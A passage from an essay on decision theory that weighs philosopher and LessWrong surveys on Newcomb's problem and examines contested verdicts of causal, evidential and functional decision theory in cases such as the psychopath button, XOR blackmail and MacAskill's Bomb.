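The only two other fields that favour one-boxing in the 2020 figures are aesthetics, with just 14 respondents, and Greek and Roman philosophy, with 17. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* takes the one-boxing side, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks the other fields by how much better they did. It tentatively suggests that aestheticians and historians have absorbed less of the culture of analytic philosophy, so they answer more like ordinary people. But philosophers of gender, race and sexuality, who should fit the same description,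 favoured two boxes by 54% to 23%. The ranking also can't be used to show that one-boxing is right, because it counts one-boxing as success.

### Polls of everyone else

It is not even clear whether ordinary people are one-boxers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three older polls that suggest they are. In one, from 1974, 652 readers sent in their choices after Martin Gardner discussed Newcomb's problem in *Scientific American*, and 74% took one box. But these readers were self-selected and had just read an argument for each side. In another, the first controlled study, which MacCrimmon and Larsson ran in 1979, 17 of 19 participants took one box, but it was unclear whether the participants understood that their choice could not affect the prediction.

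Shafir and Tversky tried to make this clearer in 1992 by replacing the mysterious predictor with a computer program that used a database of earlier choices. Of their 40 participants, 65% still took one box. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence the prediction, although they would not say that it can.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* adds two experiments. Participants imagined being on a game show where the host offers them $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions, all of them correct, has already forecast whether they will take the money. If it forecast that they would refuse, $1 million is already in their bank account. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing.

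In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (85%) one-boxed, refusing the thousand. In the second, only 31 of 92 did, and the other 66% two-boxed. The researchers had made three changes. They added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about contestants before the show and bases its prediction on it, recruited people through a different website, and asked four comprehension questions instead of two. The original two questions covered only cases in which the machine was right, while the new set also covered cases in which it was wrong.

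The researchers attribute the result mostly to the extra questions, since Shafir and Tversky had also explained how the prediction worked and still found a majority for one-boxing. They suspect that people treat any very strong correlation as if it were causal, and that thinking about a mistaken machine stops them doing so. That is plausible, but the three changes were made together, so their effects can't be separated. Each experiment also excluded about 71% of its participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. And if asking only about correct predictions nudges people towards one box, asking about mistaken ones may nudge them towards two, because it draws attention to the comparisons the dominance argument relies on.

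Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find on Newcomb's problem. According to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong discussion of their collection, most groups other than professional philosophers leaned towards one-boxing, and the largest polls came closest to an even split. Because the results are so sensitive to wording, a popular majority for either answer is weak evidence. Expert opinion deserves more weight only if something about the experts justifies it.

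### The argument from expertise

Shulman takes one box himself, but he thought the survey results were a reason to reconsider. The argument that troubled him can be spelled out as follows:

- Specialists know the arguments on both sides better than other people do.
- They had no stake in the answer before they started.
- Training in philosophy, and in decision theory especially, moves people towards two-boxing.
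- When people with no stake in a question learn more about it, they tend to move towards the right answer.
- So two-boxing is probably right.

Specialists clearly know the arguments. Some members of the public take two boxes because they hope to fool the predictor, but decision theorists understand that the problem gives them no reason to expect this. Some defend two-boxing while recognising that one-boxers get more money. A participant in the discussion of Oesterheld and Treutlein's polls pointed out that the causal theorist James Joyce describes the problem much as a one-boxer would, and agrees that a causal decision theorist would want to turn herself into a one-boxer if she could do so in time.

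It is less clear whether specialists have a stake in the answer. In an exchange on LessWrong, a one-boxer suggested that people who make a career of discussing a puzzle may not want it solved, and that priests and theologians are similarly not the best people to poll about the existence of God. His opponent replied that decision theorists have plenty of other things to discuss and, unlike many people who take up religious questions, probably had no convictions about the subject before they studied it.

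The reply seems right about careers, since nobody needs Newcomb's problem to remain unsolved to keep a job in philosophy. Few people are raised to favour two-boxing, either. But people can quickly acquire a stake in an answer. Nozick found that nearly everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, so a student may have a firm opinion by the end of the first lecture. Later she may publish a defence of it and teach it. One commenter on Shulman's post suggested that two-boxing also appeals to people who pride themselves on being rational, since one-boxing feels like magic and losing money for the sake of reason can feel noble.

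### Training or selection

The share of two-boxers rises from 47% among undergraduates to 60% among faculty and 70% among specialists. The claim that training moves people towards two-boxing is based on this rise, but the figures come from three different groups of people. The same pattern would appear if nobody changed their mind and two-boxers were more likely to stay in philosophy and take up decision theory.

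Philosophy of religion shows how large such an effect might be. In the 2020 survey, 78% of its specialists who chose between theism and atheism were theists, against 17% of other philosophers. Few atheists would think they should defer to these specialists, because they would suspect that many went into the field because they already believed in God. The gap between specialists and non-specialists on Newcomb's problem was also among the largest in the survey. Bourget and Chalmers warned that they could not tell from their data whether specialising changes people's views or people's views lead them to specialise.

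Established philosophers' views on Newcomb's problem don't seem to be shifting. Among those who answered both surveys, support for two-boxing went from 35% in 2009 to 33.5% in 2020, and support for one-boxing went from 23.1% to 21.7%. If training changes people's minds about the problem, it mostly does so before they become faculty members. To find out whether it does, someone would have to question the same students before and after they study decision theory, preferably under teachers who disagree with each other.

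Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes an undergraduate class that divided over the puzzle. He was surprised that few of the one-boxers accepted evidential decision theory (EDT). They argued that committing to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to put the million in the box. After some discussion, many of them agreed that the same reasoning supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent, which EDT advises against.

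Schwarz thinks this argument is most convincing if the agent knows about the problem before the predictor makes its forecast. Causal theorists agree that she should then bind herself to one-boxing if she can, but this doesn't settle what she should do if she is still free to choose after the forecast. A student who had confused these two questions might well become a two-boxer on learning to separate them, and would have changed their mind for a good reason.

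Training in a decision theory may give people real insight, but it can also spread a mistake. Elga's *Newcomb University* is a parody of causal decision theory. In it, children, animals and first-year students stay away from certain electrical outlets, and only the experts in avoiding shocks get shocked. The fact that people change their minds as they learn a theory does not show that they are learning something true.

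### Feedback and framing

Chess players and weather forecasters regularly find out that they were wrong, when they lose a game or a storm doesn't arrive as forecast. A decision theorist who is wrong about Newcomb's problem will probably never face it, and facing it would do little to correct her, because if she took both boxes and found only $1,000, she would have got what she expected.

The one-boxer in the LessWrong exchange proposed running a real version of Newcomb's problem, in which the organiser fills the opaque box according to what people say they will do. The one-boxers would win more money than the two-boxers. His opponent replied that specialists already know this argument and most are not persuaded by it. Both points seem fair. The specialists have considered the likely result of the experiment, but this also means that no result would change their minds.

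Mathematicians, like decision theorists, don't rely on experiments to find their errors, but they largely agree on what counts as a proof, so one can show another that she has made a mistake. Decision theorists agree on the calculations in Newcomb's problem but disagree about which calculation matters, so they have to rely on arguments and their own sense of what is rational in particular cases.

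Some research, mostly on two moral problems, suggests that philosophical training does not make judgments about cases very stable. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read such cases affected their judgments. So did the wording, such as whether it described the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost. The philosophers were no less susceptible to these effects than other people, even when they reported being experts on the issues.

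Bourget and Chalmers found a similar effect in 2020. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84% of those who had not yet seen the footbridge problem said that one should divert the trolley, compared with 67% of those who had seen it first.

Bourget and Chalmers concluded that order effects as strong as the one between the trolley and the footbridge may be unusual. They had also picked out nine other pairs of related questions that might affect each other, and found no significant order effects among them after correcting for the number of comparisons. Newcomb's problem was not in any of these pairs, but someone who has thought about it for twenty years is unlikely to change her answer because of the question before it.

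A more serious worry is how specialists first learned the problem. Schmidtz and Wright showed that the appeal of dominance reasoning depends on how one draws the table. If most students learn the problem from a table that favours two-boxing, their later agreement could partly reflect that presentation. This is speculation, since nobody in these surveys was asked how they had learned the problem, but even a small effect could matter because it would push everyone with the same textbook in the same direction.

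### How much the votes are worth

Such shared influences make a great difference to what a majority can show. Suppose that, before hearing from the specialists, someone thinks one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely to be right. Suppose also that each specialist has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, whichever it is, and that their errors are independent. Each vote for two-boxing then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for one-boxing divides them by 1.5. With 35 votes against 10, ten on each side cancel out and 25 remain:

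Odds for two-boxing = 1.5²⁵ ≈ 25,000 to 1

On these assumptions, it would be absurd to remain a one-boxer. But now suppose that the specialists belong to three schools, and that everyone in a school simply repeats what its founders thought. If the founders of each school had a 60% chance of being right, and two schools favour two-boxing while one favours one-boxing, the votes carry much less information:

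Odds for two-boxing = 1.5² / 1.5 = 1.5 to 1

That is a probability of 60%, the same as from asking a single specialist. The number of people in each school makes no difference. Nobody has measured how independent decision theorists are. They are presumably somewhere between these extremes, since they read each other critically and sometimes disagree with their teachers.

The first figure also depends heavily on the assumed reliability. If each specialist had a 51% chance of being right, 35 independent votes against 10 would favour two-boxing by only 2.7 to 1. If something about the field made specialists worse than chance, each right only 40% of the time, the same votes would favour one-boxing by 25,000 to 1. We cannot tell from the votes which assumption is true.

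On some questions, most people are wrong for the same reason. When researchers asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, probably because they knew it is a large, historically important city in the state. Those who said no probably knew this too, and also knew that the capital is Harrisburg. A bigger poll would not have helped, because most of the extra respondents would have relied on the same fact.

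Unlike people who have never heard of Harrisburg, decision theorists who favour two-boxing know the case for the other side. The majority for two-boxing is therefore some evidence that it is right, but that evidence is much closer in strength to the opinion of a few well-informed people than to 45 separate investigations.

### Agreement on an act and agreement on a theory

PhilPeople's *Survey questions* gives the full wording of the question as "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents were choosing an act, and people can choose the same act for very different reasons, so even a unanimous vote for two-boxing would not be an endorsement of CDT.

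One-boxers have the widest range of possible reasons. They may accept EDT or FDT, or one of the theories of Gauthier, Meacham and others that judge an act by the disposition or plan behind it. They may even accept CDT, as does the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. Others, like Schwarz's students, may be thinking about commitment and have no general theory in mind.

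A one-boxer may also doubt the description of the case. The philosopher Dilip Ninan points out that anyone who really faced Newcomb's problem should give at least a little credence to her choice affecting what is in the box. Let c be her probability that it does, and suppose that if it does, one-boxing guarantees the million and two-boxing guarantees an empty box. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing then gains her $999,000 with probability c and loses her $1,000 with probability 1 − c. By CDT's formula, she should one-box whenever c is greater than 0.001. This gives a causal theorist a reason to take one box in practice, but it is not an objection to CDT.

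Shulman considers a similar argument based on uncertainty about which theory is right. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing according to EDT and $1,000 less according to CDT. Someone who is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT might weigh an expected gain of $9,790 against an expected loss of $990, and take one box. This assumes that one can add up dollars across theories that assign different values to the same choice. Someone who accepts that assumption could vote for one-boxing while believing that two-boxing is almost certainly correct.

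Two-boxers are more uniform than one-boxers, but not all of them accept CDT. Supporters of EDT who rely on the tickle defence generally two-box too. Schwarz mentions philosophers who hold that an agent who is still deliberating should not treat her act as evidence about the past, and on that view EDT also recommends taking both boxes.

Ordinary two-boxers don't appear to reason like causal theorists. A causal theorist who took both boxes last night but does not remember her choice should hope to learn that she took only one, because that would mean she is probably rich. In the second experiment on non-philosophers, the researchers asked people to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Of the 61 who had chosen to take the thousand, 56 preferred to learn that they had taken it. Those 56 either did not draw the causal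 theorist's distinction between a good act and good news or did not think of it when answering.

A better survey would include the smoking lesion and Parfit's hitchhiker as well as Newcomb's problem, because CDT, EDT and FDT each give a different combination of answers to the three. A philosopher's three answers would reveal much more about which theory she finds plausible, although she might still give them for other reasons. Neither PhilPapers Survey included the smoking lesion, Parfit's hitchhiker or a question that named FDT.

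### Why few philosophers have assessed FDT

The surveys contain almost no evidence about what experts think of FDT. The 2009 survey came eight years before the theory's main paper. By 2020, philosophers could have read it, but few specialists had written about it, and those who had, including MacAskill and Schwarz, were mostly critical.

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit it after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz later published his report, partly to explain why the theory has trouble gaining acceptance among academic philosophers. He treats this as separate from why he thinks the theory is wrong.

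The philosopher Hilary Greaves has a more basic complaint. She says that timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are much less clear than CDT and EDT, because nobody has written them up as precisely. She is unsure whether they amount to a real competitor or some intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one.

The complaint seems fair, because Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for mapping subjunctive dependence. Without one, a specialist cannot check what FDT recommends in a new case, so she can reasonably decline to vote on it.

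Asked about the paper's cool reception, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that complaints that it failed to engage with earlier philosophy were probably justified. But he found the criticisms of the theory itself unpersuasive and thought the critics had missed some of its motivations. He also thought academic decision theorists were less interested in what would happen if someone built an intelligent agent that used a given theory. Others have said that the two groups are answering different questions, which would also explain why each finds little of use in the other's work.

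Academic philosophers have not entirely neglected FDT. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares published a paper on it in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, and some philosophers now list FDT among the alternatives to EDT for people who want to one-box. Still, most specialists have not examined the theory, so expert opinion does not count for or against it. Nor can its supporters treat the silence as a sign that philosophers have no answer to it.

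### The consensus on LessWrong

In the 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two. If each had an independent 60% chance of being right, the formula that gave odds of 25,000 to 1 for two-boxing would give odds of about 10¹¹⁴ to 1 for one-boxing. Anyone who treats the specialists' votes as independent has to explain why the readers' votes should not be treated the same way.

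There are good reasons not to treat the one-boxing majority on LessWrong as strong evidence that one-boxing is right. Shulman notes that nearly every post about decision theory on the site had either argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Many readers learned about Newcomb's problem from Yudkowsky, who presented it as a lesson about rationality and winning. Others may have stayed on the site because they already found its ideas natural. One commenter said he had met the problem elsewhere and thought one-boxing was obvious even then, which suggests selection plays a part as well as persuasion. Some of the other polls that Oesterheld and Treutlein collected also had large one-boxing majorities, apparently among similar people, but it is unclear whether LessWrong influenced these respondents or merely attracts people like them.

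LessWrong readers also know less philosophy, on average, than professional philosophers, and they can be just as attached to their answer. When Shulman polled them on how confident they were, most said they were at least 99% sure of one-boxing. Very few people could justify that much confidence on a question that divides those who have studied it most. Shulman thought that some of the disagreement might reflect the difference in training.

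The 2020 survey gives some evidence against the view, held by some people, that the disagreement arises because LessWrong readers identify with the algorithm they run while academic decision theorists identify with their physical bodies. Of the 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity, 67% favoured the psychological view, which ties a person's survival to her mind and not to her body. Among philosophers at comparable departments, 44% did. Eighteen people is a small sample, but most decision theorists seem willing to identify with something like the algorithm they run and still take both boxes.

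LessWrong readers do have a source of ideas that many philosophers have neglected: computer science research on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Researchers can prove which of these programs will cooperate. Such proofs provide some of the feedback that armchair decision theory lacks, but they bear most directly on which programs to write, and a causal theorist can agree that one should write a program that cooperates.

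Shulman guesses that new graduate students would shift towards one-boxing if they read this work, but he doubts it would move them from a majority of nearly three to one for two-boxing to LessWrong's nine to one for one-boxing. He also thinks opinion on LessWrong might move towards two-boxing if academic decision theorists argued for it there.

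## Verdicts that seem absurd

If a vote among experts can't settle which theory is right, we can look at what the theories recommend. Every major decision theory has at least one verdict that its critics call absurd. A defender can reply that the theory doesn't give that verdict, that the critic has specified the case badly, or that the verdict is correct. People often switch between these replies mid-argument, although a reply that works against one version of a case may fail against another.

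### Defecting against a copy

CDT tells an agent to defect against her exact copy, even though she knows that each of them will then get $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 they would each get if both cooperated. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should ask which choice their shared reasoning should lead to, and she does far better if it leads to cooperation.

Causal theorists generally accept that CDT recommends defecting and say that defecting is right. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz counts cooperating among FDT's "insane" recommendations, along with refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin.

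He adds that one can build cooperative agents without giving up CDT. In his version of the dilemma, the two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares about her copy's sentence as much as her own never does worse by staying silent, and does better if the copy stays silent too. This may be a good way to design an agent, but under CDT, copies who care only about themselves should still confess.

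### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published a case that troubles even some people who are happy to defect. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −100 and leaving things as they are at 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 95% chance if he presses. The two theories then value pressing as follows:

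CDT: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9

EDT: 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5

So CDT seems to recommend that Paul press. Egan thinks this would be irrational, and *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly support him. Lewis had accused evidential theorists of "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news". *Egan and Agents* directs this accusation at CDT, because if Paul follows CDT, he ignores what he would learn about himself from pressing, even though his life depends on it.

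Schwarz denies that CDT simply tells Paul to press. As Paul inclines towards pressing, he gains evidence that he is a psychopath. With the numbers above, pressing becomes the worse option once he thinks the chance that he is one is greater than 1 in 11. If he then inclines against pressing, that evidence disappears and pressing looks attractive again. A rational CDT agent would therefore end up undecided, and unsure whether he is a psychopath. This seems right for an agent who keeps track of his own deliberation, but it only partly answers the objection, because at the point of indecision CDT rates pressing as no worse than leaving the button alone, and Egan's supporters think pressing is clearly worse.

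Another reply, *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan rejects CDT's verdict on the basis of one description of Paul's situation, while CDT evaluates the act on another that is inconsistent with the first. The paper concedes that CDT can recommend acts that look like mistakes as soon as the agent has decided on them. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if a certain view of what an agent's options are is combined with a popular view of intentions.

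*Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* argues that the button is no counterexample to CDT, given what causal theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, also thinks that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, the button doesn't either. A two-boxer already disregards the evidence her act gives about a settled fact, so she has a reason to do the same in Paul's case. But Ahmed defends EDT, and someone who finds Paul's death absurd could equally take it as a reason to reconsider two-boxing.

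### Giving up chocolate

EDT's critics usually point to its verdict against smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The philosopher Huw Price has a gentler example. Suppose chocolate does not cause migraines, but the bodily state that comes before a migraine also makes people eat chocolate. Coco loves chocolate and gets migraines. Under plain EDT, he should refrain, because eating chocolate would be evidence that a migraine is coming. Most people would tell him to eat it.

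Defenders of EDT mostly deny that the theory says this. Their argument, the tickle defence, is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 200 people divide as follows in the smoking lesion problem:

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a craving | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Have no craving | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Everyone | 90 | 73 | 110 | 27 |

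Overall, 81% of smokers have the lesion, against 25% of abstainers. But among people with a craving, 90% have the lesion whether or not they smoke. So EDT permits an agent who has noticed her craving to smoke.

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent who feels no such craving always gets the same evidence from knowing her own beliefs and desires. Whatever makes her likely to smoke must work through them, since they are what she acts on. Once she knows what they are, her act gives her no further evidence of that cause. Eells called this knowledge a metatickle. Richard Jeffrey defended EDT in a similar way, and stressed that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation.

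Skyrms found a gap in this argument. He imagined an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem who keeps revising her estimate of how likely she is to take both boxes. While she is undecided, her choice is strong evidence about the forecast, so EDT favours one-boxing and she becomes more confident that she will one-box. But the surer she is, the weaker that evidence becomes. Once one-boxing raises the probability of the million by only 0.001, the increase is worth $1,000, exactly what she gives up by one-boxing. If she became any surer, EDT would favour two-boxing and she would become less sure again. Unless she starts out close to certain that she will two-box, she ends up almost sure of one-boxing but never quite decided.

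Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that she has no reason to stop there, because her choice is still slightly correlated with the forecast and so she may have more to learn about her own inclinations. In his model, the probabilities of the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing move closer together for as long as she deliberates, however undecided she is. She may lean towards one-boxing for a while, but eventually the gap is worth less than $1,000, and she becomes certain she will take both boxes. By the same reasoning, Coco can eat his chocolate.

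This works only if deliberation uncovers enough of what drives the choice. Huttegger says it does for an agent who acts "with integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. It may fail if she thinks the predictor knows something about how she chooses that she can't discover by reflection. Lewis had made a related objection. He accepted that a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem, but he wanted a theory that also guides people who don't fully know their own minds.

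Huttegger answers that imperfect people may also struggle to apply CDT, and that it is best to compare the theories as ideal agents would use them. That is fair, but someone with a hidden urge can still ask whether to eat the chocolate, and according to EDT she should not.

Others object to the medical cases themselves. Eells, and later Yudkowsky and Soares, pointed out that the smoking lesion problem requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires, which is strange because she is supposed to be weighing them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer a case called XOR blackmail, in which self-knowledge doesn't help.

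An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and can foresee how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and will not pay.

When she receives the letter, she can conclude that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses, so EDT recommends paying. But neither the letter nor the payment affects the termites, so someone disposed to pay merely loses $1,000 whenever her house has none. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. It is hard to deny that EDT recommends paying here, because the link between paying and having no termites follows from the predictor's rule and doesn't depend on any desire she could discover by introspection.

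### Having children for the sake of having been born

Schwarz's Procreation case is an objection to FDT. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He is glad to exist, and would be even if he were miserable.

Suppose he values a good life at 100, a miserable life at 60 and never having existed at 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended against having children, there is a 50% chance that he would never have been born. FDT then compares the two outputs:

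Have children: 60

Have none: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

So under FDT he should have children and be miserable. Under CDT he should not, because he already exists and would get 100 without children but only 60 with them.

This differs from the hitchhiker's problem, where the agent benefits from being someone who pays. The son gains nothing from being disposed to have children, because his disposition had no influence on his father. FDT takes the father's choice into account only because the father used the same theory. Someone who was designing only the son, and wanted him to have a good life, would not give him FDT.

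A commenter on Schwarz's blog replied that the case is impossible. If the father faced the same choice, so did the grandfather, and so on back forever, but somebody must have come first. Schwarz answered that he didn't intend the father's choice to match the son's with certainty. The regress is still awkward if everyone in the family has to be right about his father, but one ancestor who was wrong about his would be enough to start the line, and his descendants would then face the problem Schwarz describes.

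### Paying after losing the toss

Under FDT and UDT, the agent in counterfactual mugging should hand over $100 after the coin has landed heads, even though she can gain nothing by paying. Supporters of paying usually accept this verdict and defend it on the grounds that a policy of paying had the higher expected value before the toss.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post of August 2025, argues instead that she doesn't know how the coin landed. It compares her with someone who wakes in one of two identical white rooms after a coin toss. That person can take a box that gives them $10,000 if the coin landed one way and fines them $100 if it landed the other. The post argues that they should obviously take it, and that it makes no sense to ask what they should do "if the coin landed the bad way", because they can't tell how it landed.

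Counterfactual mugging has the same structure if the predictor works by simulating her. On tails, it would run a simulation in which she hears that the coin landed heads. So when she hears this, she may be the simulation, and paying may win the real her $10,000.

But the puzzle requires only that the predictor can work out what she would do. If it can do this without creating anyone who might be her, she knows that the coin landed heads. She should still pay according to FDT, so the verdict has to be defended in some other way.

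### Bomb

MacAskill's Bomb has the same structure as these cases but much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will burn slowly to death.

A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and nothing there if it predicted Left. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). It left a note saying that it predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

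Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, under FDT she should take Left. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on decision theories that he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires an agent who is certain of the state of the world, and of what each option will give her, to choose the option with the highest utility. Some people hold that nobody should be completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill answers that people should be certain of their evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty anyway.

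We assume that the simulated agent also faced a bomb and the same note. An agent following FDT asks which output of her decision function, on seeing a bomb and this note, would have the best results. The simulation ran the same function, so she imagines the prediction changing along with her output.

- If the output is "Right", the simulation took Right, the predictor planted the bomb, and she pays $100.
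- If the output is "Left", the simulation almost certainly took Left. The predictor then left the box empty, and she pays nothing. Only if the predictor made a mistake is there a bomb, and then she dies.

Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad for her to lose as dying this way. The expected costs are then:

Output "Right": about $100

Output "Left": D / 10²⁴

Left has the lower expected cost unless D is more than $10²⁶, about a trillion times the world's annual output. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use for the hitchhiker, the expected cost of Left is $10⁻¹⁸. Someone who puts no limit on D would have to pay any price to avoid the smallest risk of death, which nobody does.

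An FDT agent who sees the bomb asks what her function should output when it receives that observation, so the bomb's presence is not a given in this sum. CDT and EDT agents instead become certain that there is a bomb, and for them Left costs D and Right costs $100. Both calculations are correct, but people dispute whether she should still use the first one after seeing the bomb.

### Whether Left is the right choice

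*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of November 2021, accepts that FDT recommends Left and says that this is the right choice. Someone who would take Left almost never finds a bomb there, and otherwise keeps her $100. The post quotes a commenter who compares MacAskill to someone who calls the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it, when they should be judged by what they knew at the time.

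But the passengers boarded before anything had gone wrong, whereas the agent in Bomb chooses after seeing the bomb. She is more like someone who sees at the gate that the plane is on fire and boards anyway, because people willing to board burning planes are hardly ever offered one. The comparison with passengers supports being someone who would take Left, and MacAskill doesn't have to deny that.

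In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski gives a more careful defence. He thinks a decision problem should come with "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario", which he calls the problem's construction. He judges a policy by its expected utility over everything the construction could lead to, using the probabilities the agent has before observing anything.

The description of Bomb includes the predictor's failure rate, so the problem also covers all the cases in which an agent who would take Left finds no bomb. Judged across all the cases, the death of an agent who takes Left and does find a bomb is like a gambler's loss on a bet with excellent odds. If the description included only the bomb in Left and the $100 cost of Right, FDT would treat this as a completely different problem and recommend Right, while CDT and EDT would treat it as the same problem.

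Demski defends this standard in his answer to MacAskill's sandwich example, but that answer doesn't settle Bomb. Whether there is a bomb depends largely on what the agent would do if she saw one, while her choices on learning that she likes hummus have no effect on whether she likes it.

Demski also points out that supporters of FDT can reject Guaranteed Payoffs, because what counts as maximising utility is part of the dispute. They can say that it is CDT and EDT that fail in Bomb, since following them gives lower expected utility as judged beforehand. He mainly wants to show that taking Left is optimal in a coherent sense, and he succeeds. But the agent knows that she is in none of the cases where the policy benefits her. Unless she owes something to her past self, as in the commitment reading, it is hard to see why those cases should matter more to her than her life.

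In the discussion of the 2021 post, another defender said that Left is reasonable because the scene is "almost completely not real". An agent who would take Left hardly ever faces the bomb outside the predictor's imagination. A critic replied that whatever is happening to her is real by definition. The predictor in Bomb can make mistakes, so the scene can happen to someone who would take Left, and MacAskill is asking about someone it has happened to.

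### Whether FDT really recommends Left

Wei Dai noticed that MacAskill's description leaves out what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she will take Left, since it is free and safe, and the predictor will put no bomb there unless it makes a mistake. An agent who does see a bomb can then infer that the predictor made a mistake. Her choice now doesn't affect the prediction, which depended on how she would respond to an empty box. Under UDT she should take Right, and Dai presumes that the same is true of FDT.

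Dai thinks one version of the objection works, at least for human beings, if the simulated agent does see a bomb. The agent cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, she can reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated, because the simulation ends as soon as she has chosen, but that taking Left will kill her if she is real. So she should take Right.

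UDT cannot reach the same conclusion, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and cannot represent a preference about which person in them is "me". In effect, it makes her care about her copies. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai answered that she could say she had made no such commitment, and he wasn't sure how to argue with her. He thinks the problem matters less for AI systems, since nobody needs to build one with selfish values of this kind.

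The note causes another problem. A commenter on the August 2025 post pointed out that an agent might see no note, a note predicting Left or a note predicting Right. The agent can choose either box in each case, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies, and one of them is to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts. If the predictor always left a truthful note, an agent with this policy would make the prediction wrong every time, so the predictor could not have such a low failure rate.

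The commenter therefore supposed that the predictor leaves notes at random. To keep its failure rate, it must leave truthful notes extremely rarely. If its notes are reliable but rare, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note says there is a bomb in Left. FDT recommends this policy, so following it would save her life.

These objections show that Bomb needs to be stated more carefully, but the problem remains. We can stipulate that the predictor simulates the agent facing a bomb and a note predicting Right. If the simulated agent takes Right, the predictor sets up that scene. Otherwise, it leaves Left empty and writes no such note. An agent whose simulation takes Left receives the note only if the predictor errs, so there is no contradiction. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem works the same way. The calculation above uses this version of Bomb,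 in which FDT takes Left.

The August 2025 post also accepts that FDT takes Left, but denies that the agent knows she will burn when she does. As in the white rooms, she cannot know whether she is the real agent or the simulation. The odds strengthen this point. If she would take Left, the simulation always faces the bomb, while the real agent faces it only once in 10²⁴ times. So when she sees a bomb, she is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left keeps the real box empty.

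*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay, makes two replies. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she isn't the simulation. Second, if she is the simulation and is self-interested, she has no reason to care what happens to someone else in the real world. A commenter on the 2025 post suggested a simpler change, letting the predictor analyse the agent's brain without simulating her. Then she can't be a simulation, and FDT still seems to recommend Left.

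FDT is less alarming if the agent has realistic doubts about the predictor. Let h be her initial probability that the story about the predictor is false and that she would find a bomb and this note whatever her function outputs. The expected cost of Left then rises by h × D, while Right still costs about $100. If D is $1,000,000, FDT recommends Right whenever h is more than 1 in 10,000. Hardly anyone could trust a dead stranger's predictions enough to put h below that. So FDT recommends Left only if we stipulate more confidence than a real person who found such a note would have.

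### Absurd verdicts without the bad luck

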